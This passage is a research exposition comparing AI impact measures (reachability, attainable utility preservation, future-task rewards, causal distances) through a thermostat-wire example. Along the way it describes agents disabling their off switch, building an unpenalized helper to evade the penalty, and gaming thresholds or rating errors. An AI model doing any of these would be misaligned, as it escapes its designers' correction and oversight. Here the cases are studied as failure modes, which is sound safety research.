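This measure can detect the cut wire on a mild day. Suppose the room's temperature is the only measurement, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will turn the dial tomorrow. With the wire intact, the probability that the room stays at 20 is 0.9. If the robot is turned on and cuts the wire, the probability is 1. So R is 0.1, even though the most likely future is the same in both cases. The measure detects the difference because it includes the less likely futures in which somebody uses the dial, not because it uses a different baseline. If the robot were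 certain that nobody would touch the dial, R would again be zero.

Adding measurements shrinks the measured difference. Suppose the list also includes ten coin tosses that the robot can't influence. Each combination of heads and tails has a probability of 1/1,024, so the largest difference falls from 0.1 to about 0.0001. With a billion measurements, one cut wire would barely change the result. The formula still works for the purpose Armstrong and Levinstein had in mind, because an AI that forces the world into one particular future makes a single combination almost certain. They also allow for "softer" versions. For small side effects, adding up the differences would be better than taking the largest, because the coin tosses wouldn't change the total. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact measure that had implemented the comparison of probabilities.

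Armstrong and Levinstein also consider defining a low impact as one that is hard to detect. An ideal observer looks at randomly chosen facts about the future, and the fewer it needs to work out that the AI was on, the greater the AI's impact. This definition, too, depends on what the observer can see. Someone who saw the wire would discover the cut at once, but would never discover it from the temperatures of a mild week alone.

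### Welcome and unwelcome changes

A measure based only on how much has changed doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that people want low negative impact, and that nobody can define all the negative impacts in advance. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that controls a chemical plant. It is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Several reactions make the same product, but the one that produces the least waste may produce toxic waste, while another releases a larger mass of harmless oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help, because the plant either shuts down or risks releasing poison. The same penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a way to do so at no cost.

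In the thermostat example, repairing the wire and breaking it can also change the final temperature by the same amount. If the wire is already broken and the room has cooled to 10 degrees, a robot that repairs it leaves the room 10 degrees warmer than it would have been. A robot that breaks the wire in a warm room when it is 10 degrees outside leaves the room 10 degrees colder.

One reply is to permit the effects that people want. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the benefit people hope for is much easier to describe than every possible harm. If the AI's job is to send a message, the measure can compare worlds with and without the AI in which the same message went out, so that the message itself isn't penalized. But the measure then offers no safeguard against the message, which could be dangerous.

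*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline but penalises its agent only for changes that make things worse, which the agent judges by estimating the value of states in imagined situations. If these estimates are right, the agent is no longer penalised for repairs. However, impact measures were supposed to avoid the need to estimate the value of every state correctly.

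Naiff and Goel reply that learning what counts as a large impact may be easier than learning what people value. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a big event. Where people disagree about impact, a designer can count an act as impactful if anyone thinks it is. Mistakes also matter less, because overestimating an impact only makes the agent more cautious. The measure has to be accurate mainly for the mild actions the agent is likely to take. Naiff and Goel suggest training a model on people's ratings of impact, but warn that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the ratings. Lindner and colleagues propose consulting the designer when the penalty is high, so that the designer can decide whether the change is welcome.

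Asking people is a reasonable way to deal with the chemical plant, where there is toxic waste for them to judge. It helps less with the wire on a mild day, because a measure based on temperatures stays at zero and gives no reason to ask.

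## Do measures of lost options capture structural change?

When it is 20 degrees outside, cutting the wire leaves the room at 20 degrees, and the only effect is that nobody can use the dial to change the temperature. Option-based measures suit this case better because they compare what an agent can still achieve from two situations instead of comparing the situations themselves. Researchers proposed three of them between 2018 and 2020: relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task reward.

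### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues begin by defining how reachable a state y is from a state x. Let N be the number of steps an agent takes to get from x to y, and let γᵣ be a discount factor of at most 1. Then:

R(x; y) = the highest value of E[γᵣᴺ] that any policy can achieve

With γᵣ = 0.99, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.99, a state 100 steps away has about 0.37, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. With γᵣ = 1, distance doesn't matter, and R is the probability that the agent can ever reach the state.

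A designer could penalize 1 − R(s; b), the difficulty of getting from the actual state s back to the baseline b. But with γᵣ = 1 this hits its maximum as soon as the agent does something irreversible, so after breaking one vase the agent can break a hundred more for free. Relative reachability looks at all states instead:

d(s, b) = average over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The agent gets a penalty for every state that has become harder to reach, and no credit for states that have become easier to reach.

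In the thermostat room, suppose that it is 20 degrees outside, the robot can turn the dial, and nobody can repair the wire. For simplicity, we count only the temperatures at which the room can settle. With the wire intact, there are 11, from 15 to 25. If the robot leaves the freezer open, the room can still settle at all 11, so with γᵣ = 1 the penalty is zero. If the robot cuts the wire, the room can settle only at 20. The robot has lost 10 of its 11 options, so the penalty is 10/11, or about 0.91.

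The same cut scored zero in every comparison of temperatures. The result differs here because the definition of R includes the words "any policy", so calculating R requires working out what would happen if the robot turned the dial to 25, even if it never will.

With a discount, the measure also registers changes that only slow the robot down. In the table, a temperature counts as reached once the room is within half a degree of it, and the robot is assumed to use the dial as well as it can.

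| Change | Penalty, γᵣ = 1 | Penalty, γᵣ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Freezer left open | 0 | 0.005 |
| Heater damaged to half strength | 0 | 0.02 |
| Wire cut, repair takes the robot 10 steps | 0 | 0.09 |
| Wire cut, repair impossible | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Without a discount, a cut that the robot could repair carries no penalty, even if the robot never repairs it. With a discount, the penalty grows with the length of the repair, reaching about 0.57 if the repair takes 100 steps, but it doesn't grow with the price of the parts. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their measure accounts for the time it takes to reach a state but not for any reward lost on the way, and they suggest adding a term for that loss.

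Counting only temperatures matters because the published formula averages over complete states, which include the condition of every wire and vase. Suppose there are many vases, all whole, and γᵣ = 1. Breaking one makes half of all complete states unreachable, because that vase is whole in half of them, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second removes half of what is left and adds only 0.25, and a third adds 0.125. The penalty grows with the damage, but it gives an agent that has already broken a few vases little reason to spare the rest. Cutting an old wire that leads nowhere would carry the same 0.5 penalty as breaking the first vase.

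Counting one feature at a time avoids this. With ten rooms and 11 temperatures each, there are 110 goals. Cutting one room's wire loses 10 of them (0.09), cutting a cable that serves all ten rooms loses 100 (0.91), and cutting the old wire loses none. This provides the weighting that a simple list of wires couldn't, but a designer has to choose the features. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning a weight for each state from human feedback instead.

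### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals in place of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may have nothing to do with the task. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward as well as possible. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, penalizes an action by how much it changes these totals compared with doing nothing (written ∅):

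penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Dividing by the sum on the right keeps the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

AUP gives nearly the same result for the cut as relative reachability if the auxiliary set has one reward for each of the 11 temperatures, and each reward gives 1 once, when the room settles at that temperature. If we ignore the discount, the total attainable reward falls from 11 to 1, so the scaled penalty is 10/11. Krakovna and colleagues point out that AUP generalizes relative reachability in roughly this way, with one reward function per state.

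The absolute value in AUP's penalty matters when the robot does something useful. Suppose the wire is already cut, and the robot can repair it today but not later because it has to return its tools. Relative reachability doesn't penalize the repair, since no temperature becomes harder to reach. AUP penalizes the full change of 10. It then divides by the total for doing nothing, which is only 1 in the broken room, so the scaled penalty for the repair is 10/1 = 10, eleven times the penalty for the original damage. A designer can avoid this gap by averaging over the auxiliary rewards instead, which gives 0.91 for both the damage and the repair.

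Turner and colleagues penalized gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals because a measure that ignores gains wouldn't discourage the agent from hiding or disabling its off switch. An agent that its designers are about to switch off will soon be unable to achieve anything, so hiding or disabling the switch leaves it much more able to achieve almost every goal than doing nothing would. The designers need to be able to switch the agent off in order to correct it.

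The one-step comparison can understate gains, though. If the agent can disable the switch now or one step later, it loses almost nothing by waiting, so the two totals hardly differ. In an example from the paper, disabling the switch incurs a penalty of 1 instead of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for the paper's discount factor. Similarly, if the robot could keep its tools, a one-step comparison would penalize it very little for mending the wire. The paper's remedy is to compare the totals at the end of inaction rollouts several steps long.

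### Rewarding future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a similar measure from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that somebody may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. If the agent has broken the vase, it can't put flowers in it later. So the agent receives an extra reward for being able to complete an unknown future task:

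extra reward(s) = β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

Here F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent needs to complete that task from s. The weight β sets how much future tasks count. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, as if the task had a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. In the paper, every state is equally likely to be the goal.

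In the thermostat room, suppose the future task is equally likely to be any of the 11 temperatures, and ignore the discount. When the current task ends, the robot gets an extra β if the wire is intact and β/11 if it is cut, so cutting the wire loses the robot about 0.91β.

In this basic form, the reward gives the agent a reason to interfere, as the starting-state baseline did with the sushi, because any future task that involves the food becomes impossible once somebody eats it. The researchers therefore add a reference agent, which starts the future task from the inaction baseline. The first agent earns the reward only when both have reached the goal. If the two need n and n′ steps in a deterministic environment, the value is γ to the power of the larger number. The first agent then gains nothing by keeping a task possible that would otherwise have become impossible. In deterministic environments,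 this creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline, and the paper proves that it gives no reason to interfere, though the proof is weaker when chance events are involved.

The reference agent also removes any reward for repairs. If the robot mends a wire that would otherwise have stayed broken, the reference agent can still reach only 20 degrees, and the robot's extra reward stays at β/11. The basic form would have given it the full β.

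Counting future tasks also detects ordinary changes of state. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot planner, adds the expected cost of later tasks to the cost of the present one. In one example where no mechanism changes, a shortsighted robot clears a block out of its way by putting it in the blue region, which the next task needs, and then has to move it again. The anticipatory robot puts the block in the white region, which takes slightly more effort at first.

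The table compares the three measures, using averages and ignoring discounts.

| What the robot does | Relative reachability | AUP | Future tasks, with reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the freezer open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cuts a wire nobody can repair | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91β |
| Repairs a wire that would have stayed broken | 0 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Cuts the wire but can heat the room itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |

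### Is the state of the world the wrong thing to measure?

Turner has argued that world state is the wrong abstraction for impact. States can differ in countless ways, and the states alone don't determine which differences matter, but goals do. Turner and colleagues point out that spilled paint interferes with every objective that involves a clean floor, and damaged factory equipment with every product made using it. On this view, the size of an event's impact depends on how it changes someone's ability to get what they want, regardless of how much matter it moves.

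The thermostat room supports the argument. The freezer changes the temperature by 5 degrees and the cut doesn't change it at all, but the cut is what ruins plans. The same is true in the Box gridworld, a small simulated grid in which an agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box into a corner moves it no further than pushing it to one side, but nobody can get it out of the corner again.

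*Conservative Agency* still describes its penalty as a distance between states, each represented by a list of numbers, one for each auxiliary goal. But this distance depends on the environment's mechanisms, so it can reflect structural change. Two rooms at 20 degrees, one with a working wire and one without, have the same temperature but very different lists. The designer also no longer has to decide whether the wire is a variable or part of the structure. A model that changes the room's equation and a model with a switch variable W give the same list, as long as the calculation covers what happens when the robot turns the dial.

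A more damaging reply is that the penalty now depends on the choice of auxiliary goals, just as earlier penalties depended on the choice of features. If none of the goals involves temperature, the agent gets no penalty for cutting the wire. Turner and colleagues answer that goals are connected. For example, a person who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, although hiking has nothing to do with airports. If the ability to achieve one goal usually rises and falls with the ability to achieve others, then protecting a random handful should protect most of the rest. Whether this is true of a given environment is an empirical question, and their experiments give some evidence on it.

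The calculation also needs a correct model. In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues had the agent build R from its own experience, by recording which states led to which and keeping the shortest routes. The agent adds routes to this record but never removes them. If the recorded state included only the temperature and the dial, a robot that had once warmed the room to 25 degrees would still count 25 as reachable after the cut. Recording the wire as well would solve this. The designer therefore doesn't have to specify how much each wire matters, but still has to make sure that the agent represents it.

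### What the experiments tested

The first experiments used gridworlds small enough for the agent to store a separate value for every state. In the Box gridworld, the shortest path to the goal pushes the box into a corner, and a slightly longer one pushes it to the right. Pushing it to the right is also irreversible in a sense, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box after pushing it back. A penalty on 1 − R(s; b) was therefore at its maximum on either path, and agents with this penalty scored 0 with every baseline, as did agents with no penalty. Agents with relative reachability or AUP took the longer path and scored close to 1. Krakovna and colleagues averaged these results over 20 runs and used the best-performing weight for each penalty, so the results show how the measures perform when tuned well.

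Turner and colleagues compared AUP with several variants in five gridworlds, each testing for one side effect or bad incentive. The auxiliary set contained 30 random reward functions. The agents with simulated inaction planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. The table shows which agents behaved as intended.

| Agent | Crate in corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling off switch | Undoing a rescue | Blocking a delivery |
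|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP penalizing decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without simulated inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

This doesn't show that random goals are better than states, because the researchers expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if they gave it AUP's stepwise baseline and its penalty on gains. They found it more telling that five random reward functions were enough for the crate. If goals were unconnected, they would have needed an enormous number before one happened to resemble "don't push the crate into the corner".

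The off-switch test is the closest of these tests to the cut wire, because an agent that disables the switch removes a mechanism. Both variants that penalized only losses failed this test, and Krakovna and colleagues got the same result with the inaction baseline. Disabling the switch made the agent more capable, so measuring its lost options produced no penalty. Penalizing gains as well fixed this but increased the penalty for welcome changes such as repairs, which Krakovna and colleagues also noted.

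For the future-task reward, Krakovna and colleagues added versions of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which an agent collects coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes against walls. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so an agent rewarded only for being able to return to the starting state lost that reward whether or not it pushed any boxes, and it pushed them. This agent and one with no extra reward both averaged two side effects per episode with two boxes and three with three boxes. An agent with the exact future-task reward caused none with two boxes, but the exact calculation ran out of memory with three. When a neural network estimated the values instead, the average was 0.53 with two boxes and 1.04 with three. In the sushi restaurant, the agent with the exact future-task reward interfered in every episode without the reference agent and in none with it.

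Memory was the main obstacle to using larger environments, because relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states. *SafeLife 1.0* concluded in 2019 that both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before use in large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP on SafeLife, which has billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, and its agent moves across a grid of living and dead cells, creating and destroying cells. The agent earns rewards for building grey cells in marked places or removing red ones, but has no instruction to spare the green patterns nearby. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells at the end of an episode differ from what they would have been without the agent.

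The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward, in place of a goal chosen by hand. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward before training on the task with the AUP penalty. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

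| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells, with sources of random new cells | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A plain penalty on the difference from the starting state spared more green cells than AUP did in two of the tasks, the one where the agent removes red cells and the one where it builds among more green cells. But the agent earned less reward with this penalty in every task, and when random new cells kept appearing, it usually earned none because it wandered erratically. This fits the earlier objection to state comparisons in environments that change by themselves.

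It is less clear why AUP worked. One auxiliary reward was enough in SafeLife, although the small crate gridworld had needed about five. Using four or eight in SafeLife made the results worse, which surprised Turner and colleagues. They suspected that destroying a pattern lowers the value of most goals at once. They also suggested that the penalty might have helped the agent learn the task for reasons unrelated to side effects. The results provide little evidence about structural change, because no agent can change the Game of Life's single rule. SafeLife tests whether agents spare fragile patterns, which are more like a vase (part of the state) than a wire (part of the causal structure).

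More recent tests on language-model agents keep the form of AUP's penalty but change what it measures. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces each attainable utility with a score that a smaller language model gives to a proposed action, and penalizes the action by how far its scores differ from those of a cautious alternative. In one text-based adventure game, with a target of 10%, ethical violations fell from 21.5% of steps to 10.9%, while reward fell from 54 to 49. The method doesn't calculate what the agent could still achieve, so a cut wire would raise the penalty only if one of the smaller models detected it. Other systems rely on labels. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes a guard that blocks actions that are hard to reverse, and a widely used standard that lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only or destructive. These marks are only advisory,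 and they don't distinguish deleting one file from deleting the settings that a whole office depends on.

### Whose options?

All three measures count the agent's own options, and the agent may have more or fewer options than other people. Suppose the robot has a built-in heater strong enough to bring the room to any of the 11 temperatures. After cutting the wire it can still reach all of them, so the penalty is zero, even though the tenants' dial no longer works. Or suppose the robot has no arms and could never turn the dial. It can reach only one temperature, which is the same before and after the cut, so it again loses no options.

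The measures work when the agent's options happen to overlap with those of the people around it. A wheeled robot can't climb stairs, so it loses no options by removing the banister. Making the agent more capable doesn't solve the problem, because an agent with more ways to get what it wants depends less on the mechanisms people use. Turner and colleagues mention a related limit, that an agent's distant effects may not show up in its auxiliary values.

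Stuart Armstrong has described how an agent could deliberately exploit this gap, under either relative reachability or AUP, by building a second agent. Both penalties apply only to changes in what the first agent can achieve, and the second agent, or subagent, has no penalty. Suppose the robot builds a helper with its own heater. Whenever the robot asks for one of the 11 temperatures, the helper provides it. The rest of the time, the helper pursues the robot's task by any means, which may include cutting every wire in the building. The robot can still settle the room at any of the 11 temperatures, so its attainable utilities don't change. Simulating inaction doesn't help either, because the helper is still ready to obey at the end of every simulation.

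If the helper made the robot more capable than before, AUP would penalize the increase, but the robot could program the helper to refuse just enough requests to cancel out the gain. Under relative reachability, the robot wouldn't need to do this, because that measure ignores gains. Counting the helper's abilities as the robot's own could close the loophole, but it requires defining which of the things a robot builds or influences are its subagents. This is difficult, because even a thermostat acts on its own once somebody has set it. The gridworld agents could only move in four directions or stay still, so they couldn't build a helper. Their good behaviour is therefore no evidence that a more capable agent wouldn't exploit the loophole.

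### Protecting other people's options

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, count the effects on others directly. In the simplest version, the agent works alone until its task ends in some state s′, and then others act. The agent doesn't need to know who they are. It has a list of possible value functions V, each of which gives the total reward that somebody could expect from a given state onwards, and a probability P(V) for each. When the task ends, the agent receives an extra reward:

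final reward = α₁ × task reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) V(s′)

The weights α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients. The agent is indifferent to everyone else when α₂ = 0 and ignores its own task when α₁ = 0.

Suppose each of 11 equally likely tenants wants a different temperature and assigns a value of 1 to getting it. The sum is 1 while the wire is intact. Cutting the wire lowers it to 1/11, whether or not the robot has its own heater. If walking round the wire lowers the robot's reward by 0.2, as the detour round the vase did, and we set α₁ and γ to 1, the robot leaves the wire intact whenever α₂ is above 0.22. Building a helper that locks the tenants out would now lower the robot's reward as much as cutting the wire would.

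The same formula rewards the robot for mending a broken wire, so it encourages the robot to make improvements as well as to avoid damage. For designers who only want the robot to avoid damage, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replace V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The robot then gains no reward for a repair but still loses reward for causing damage. They warn that an agent might still do some harm and then just enough good to make up for it.

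Another version uses the lowest V on the list instead of the average, to guard against rare disasters. But if one possible tenant wants 30 degrees, which the thermostat never reaches, the lowest value is 0 both before and after the cut, so the robot can cut the wire without penalty. A designer who knows who the others are can also give each of them a separate coefficient.

A further version covers people who are present while the agent works by adding a share of the reward they are likely to be receiving at each step. In the researchers' example, an agent takes a tool from a workshop's shed and carries it around for its whole shift. If the agent puts the tool back at the end, nobody has lost it for good, so the version that counts only the final state would register no problem. The new version gives the agent a reason to return the tool as soon as it has finished with it.

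Because V can include welfare as well as abilities, this approach also covers harms that break nothing. If the robot's cleaning fluid makes someone ill for a week, the robot's options stay the same, but the person's expected reward falls. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* similarly combines a penalty for side effects with theory of mind, the ability to estimate what others think and want.

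However, the agent then needs to know something about what people value, which random auxiliary goals were meant to avoid. The list of value functions can be rough, as it was for the 11 tenants, but each function has to depend on the right variables. If the robot has learned from watching tenants that they are content whenever the room is at the temperature they like, its value function may depend only on temperature. On a mild day, a tenant who likes 20 degrees then appears as well off with a cut wire as with a working one.

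## Can an impact measure be defined on the causal structure itself?

Measures of lost options penalize a robot for cutting the wire only if the cut makes some goal harder to reach for whoever the measure covers. A more direct penalty would compare mechanisms. If F′ is the set of equations that govern the room after the robot's action, and F is the set that would have governed it otherwise, the robot's reward would be:

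total reward = task reward − λ × d(F′, F)

Nobody appears to have published a test of an agent with a penalty of this kind. Naiff and Goel show that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both fit a different formula:

penalty = Σᵣ wᵣ × f(Vᵣ(b) − Vᵣ(s))

Here Vᵣ is how much of reward r the agent could still collect, wᵣ is a weight, and f either keeps only the losses or takes the absolute value. Mechanisms matter in this formula only through the rewards they make attainable. Work from 2026, such as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, still builds on attainable utility preservation rather than causal structure.

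Researchers in reinforcement learning do estimate causal structure, but for other purposes. *ELDEN* (2023) gives an agent a bonus for going where its model gives uncertain predictions of which objects affect one another. This is nearly the opposite of an impact penalty, because it encourages new interactions. *Causal Process Models* (2025) does penalize arrows, by 0.1 each by default, but these are the arrows a model uses to make predictions, and the penalty keeps the model simple.

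Four measures could be adapted or developed to capture an agent's impact on causal structure. Two of them, counting arrows and comparing mechanisms, come from causal inference, where researchers use them to score learned models. A third, confining changes behind an interface, could be drawn from a logic for reasoning about software and other systems. The fourth, a penalty on switch variables, is the only one proposed with side effects in mind, but it appeared in a forum comment with no formula or test.

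### Counting changed arrows

The simplest comparison counts the arrows that differ between two causal graphs. Researchers call this count the structural Hamming distance and use it to compare a graph learned from data with the true one. Cutting the wire removes the arrow from S to T and adds one from O to T, so it scores 2. Leaving the freezer open scores 0, and so does cutting an old wire that leads nowhere. Cutting a cable that serves ten rooms scores 20.

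The score doesn't depend on the weather, and the penalty applies as soon as the robot cuts the wire. But the count misses every change that leaves the arrows in place. If the robot damages the heater so that the 0.5 in the room's equation falls to 0.01, the score is still 0, even though the room now needs about 69 steps to close half the gap between its temperature and the setting.

*A Ladder of Causal Distances* (Peyrard and West, 2020) gives a worse example. Two models each have a single arrow, from the daily dose of a drug to the gain in life expectancy. In one model the drug lengthens life, and in the other it shortens life by the same amount. The models imply opposite policies, but none of their arrows differ. The equivalent in the thermostat room is a robot that crosses two wires so that the dial works backwards and a setting of 25 cools the room to 15.

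A designer could ignore weak arrows, as *Causal Process Models* does when the estimated force along an arrow falls below a threshold, 0.1 by default. If the same threshold applied to the numbers in the room's equation, reducing 0.5 to 0.01 would count as removing an arrow, but reducing it to 0.11 would carry no penalty. An agent that gained from weakening the heater would therefore learn to stop just above the threshold.

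*Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (2013) proposes a distance that counts wrong predictions instead of arrows. The distance is the number of ordered pairs of variables for which the learned graph wrongly predicts what happens to one when somebody sets the other. A reversed arrow produces errors, but an extra arrow produces none, because estimating its strength from data will show that it has no influence. This makes sense for scoring a learned graph, but an agent that leaves a plank leaning between the door and the dial has added an arrow that does have an influence. The distance is still 0 if we treat the original graph as the true one and the changed graph as the learned one.

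### Comparing mechanisms

To capture the strength and direction of an influence, we have to compare the equations. Suppose the temperature also fluctuates at random, so that each step adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Each mechanism now gives a probability distribution for the next temperature, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are:

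D(P‖Q) = average, under P, of ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The unit of divergence is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ².

If the room and the weather are both at 20 degrees, cutting the wire changes the mean of the next temperature from 20 + 0.5(S − 20) to 20. With σ = 1, the divergence is therefore 0.125(S − 20)² nats. It is 0 at the usual setting of 20 and 3.125 at a setting of 25, and it averages 1.25 over the 11 settings.

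Whether this measure detects the cut therefore depends on which settings it averages over. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) splits the divergence between two datasets into one term per mechanism, and an unchanged mechanism contributes zero. Because the method is meant to explain a shift that has already appeared in data, each term depends on the combinations of causes that occur. If the tenants always leave the dial at 20 and the weather stays mild, the term for the cut is zero.

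An impact measure would have to average over interventions, including ones that nobody makes. Wildberger, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interventional Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give a formula for this, although they use it to compare a learned model with the truth:

divergence = average over tests e of Σⱼ E[D(Pⱼ‖Qⱼ)]

Each test e changes some of the mechanisms, such as by setting the dial. The sum covers only the mechanisms that the test leaves unchanged, and Pⱼ and Qⱼ are the two models' distributions for variable j given its causes. For models with the same graph, the result is zero only if the models are identical, provided that each mechanism is left unchanged in at least one test and the tests cover the relevant values of its causes. The intact and damaged rooms can share a graph if both include arrows from S and O to T, with a weight of zero on any arrow that has no effect.

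The table gives both scores for several changes, with the room and the weather at 20 degrees.

| Change | Arrows changed | Divergence at S = 20 | Average over 11 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezer left open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heater damaged to half strength | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Cooling unit left running | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heater almost disabled (0.5 to 0.01) | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Wire cut | 2 | 0 | 1.25 |
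| Dial made to work backwards | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The averages measure impact better than the arrow count does. Almost disabling the heater scores nearly as much as cutting the wire, and reversing the dial scores four times as much, which seems right because the dial then does the opposite of what people expect.

However, the result depends heavily on the noise. If the temperature fluctuated by only 0.1 degrees, the same cut would score 125 nats, and in the original room without noise it would score infinity. Peyrard and West allow other distances between distributions, such as the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the cut wire, this is the difference between the two means, which averages about 1.4 degrees over the 11 settings regardless of the noise.

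Someone also has to choose the interventions and their weights. Peyrard and West use equal weights by default but let the user change them, since a user who knows which interventions are critical may want to weight them accordingly. *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) also lets the user put all the weight on a single intervention. If the weights follow actual use, and tenants choose one of the other ten settings on a tenth of all days, the cut scores about 0.14 instead of 1.25. Choosing interventions and weights is much like choosing auxiliary goals in attainable utility preservation. If none of the tests involves the dial, cutting the wire on a mild day carries no penalty.

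The agent also needs to know how the room would respond to settings that nobody has tried. In *Quantifying causal influences* (2012), Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues point out that observation alone can't show this, even to someone who knows every arrow in the causal graph. The agent would need experiments or general knowledge about how heaters work.

### The strength of an arrow

Janzing and colleagues wanted to distinguish strong arrows from weak ones. They picture each arrow as a wire between electronic devices and define its strength as the effect of cutting the wire. The device at the far end still needs an input, so they feed it random values of the disconnected cause, drawn with their usual frequencies but independently of everything else. For a vaccine, this would mean giving the same number of doses to people chosen at random instead of to those who asked for them. The arrow's strength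 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original distribution of all the variables and the distribution after the cut.

When the causes are independent and everything is linear and normally distributed, their result simplifies to:

strength = ½ ln(1 + α² Var(X)/Var(noise))

Here α is the number that multiplies the cause X in the equation. For the arrow from the dial to the temperature, α is 0.5. The 11 settings have a variance of 10 if they are equally likely. If we treat the setting as normally distributed with that variance, the arrow's strength is about 0.63 nats. It falls to 0.24 when the heater runs at half strength and to 0.0005 when the heater is almost disabled. A designer could penalize the loss of arrow strength, which would solve the problem of weak arrows. But because the formula squares α, the arrow has the same strength when the dial works backwards, so this penalty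 would miss the change with the highest divergence in the table.

Strength also depends on how often people use something. Janzing and colleagues distinguish an arrow's actual influence, given how much its cause varies, from its potential influence, the most information it could carry. They prefer actual influence because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from limited data. That preference can be dangerous when measuring side effects. If somebody pulls a fire alarm on one day in 10,000, the handle's actual influence on the bell is about 0.0015 bits, so an agent could disconnect it with almost no penalty. Its potential influence is 1 bit, but so is a doorbell's, so potential influence doesn't reflect how much more the alarm matters. Amodei and colleagues found the same weakness in empowerment.

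Redundancy causes another problem. *Quantifying causal influences* gives an example in which several identical signals feed a device that follows the majority. Cutting any one of them has no effect, so each arrow has a strength of zero, although together they carry a full bit. Similarly, if a smoke alarm sounds when at least two of its three sensors detect smoke, a robot that disconnects one sensor gets no penalty, even though the alarm can no longer tolerate another failure. A comparison of mechanisms would detect the disconnection if its tests included cases in which the sensors disagree.

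None of these scores depends on how much the downstream effects matter. Janzing and colleagues require that the strength of an arrow from X to Y not depend on what Y influences. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between whole rooms behaves similarly. Suppose the room contains an incubator of eggs whose temperature follows the room's. The equation for the eggs hasn't changed, so it adds nothing to the divergence, and cutting this room's wire scores the same 1.25 as cutting the wire to a broom cupboard. Including the eggs would increase the Wasserstein distance between the rooms, but the increase would depend only on how many degrees the eggs cool, not on whether they hatch.

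An arrow's strength also doesn't depend on who sets its cause. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) explains that arrow strength measures all the information that passes along the arrow, whether it originated in the cause or in the cause's own causes. The arrow from the dial therefore has the same strength whether the tenants turn the dial or only the robot does.

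### Penalizing changes to switch variables

The forum comment about switch variables suggested that an agent should model them explicitly and preserve them. A simple penalty based on this idea would be:

d = Σₖ wₖ × |Wₖ − Wₖᵇ|

Here Wₖ is the actual value of switch k, Wₖᵇ is its value in the baseline, and wₖ is its weight. If the wire has a weight of 1, cutting it scores 1 at any outdoor temperature, while leaving the freezer open and turning the dial each score 0. The agent only needs to track the switches, and the penalty applies immediately.

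If every switch had equal weight, the penalty would have the same fault as a list of wires, because cutting any wire would count the same regardless of what the wire does. One solution is to weight each switch by the divergence between the mechanisms it selects. The weight is then 1.25 for the room's wire, 12.5 for a cable that serves ten rooms and 0 for an old wire that leads nowhere. This gives a cut the same penalty as the comparison of mechanisms does, but it also has the same problem of how to choose the interventions.

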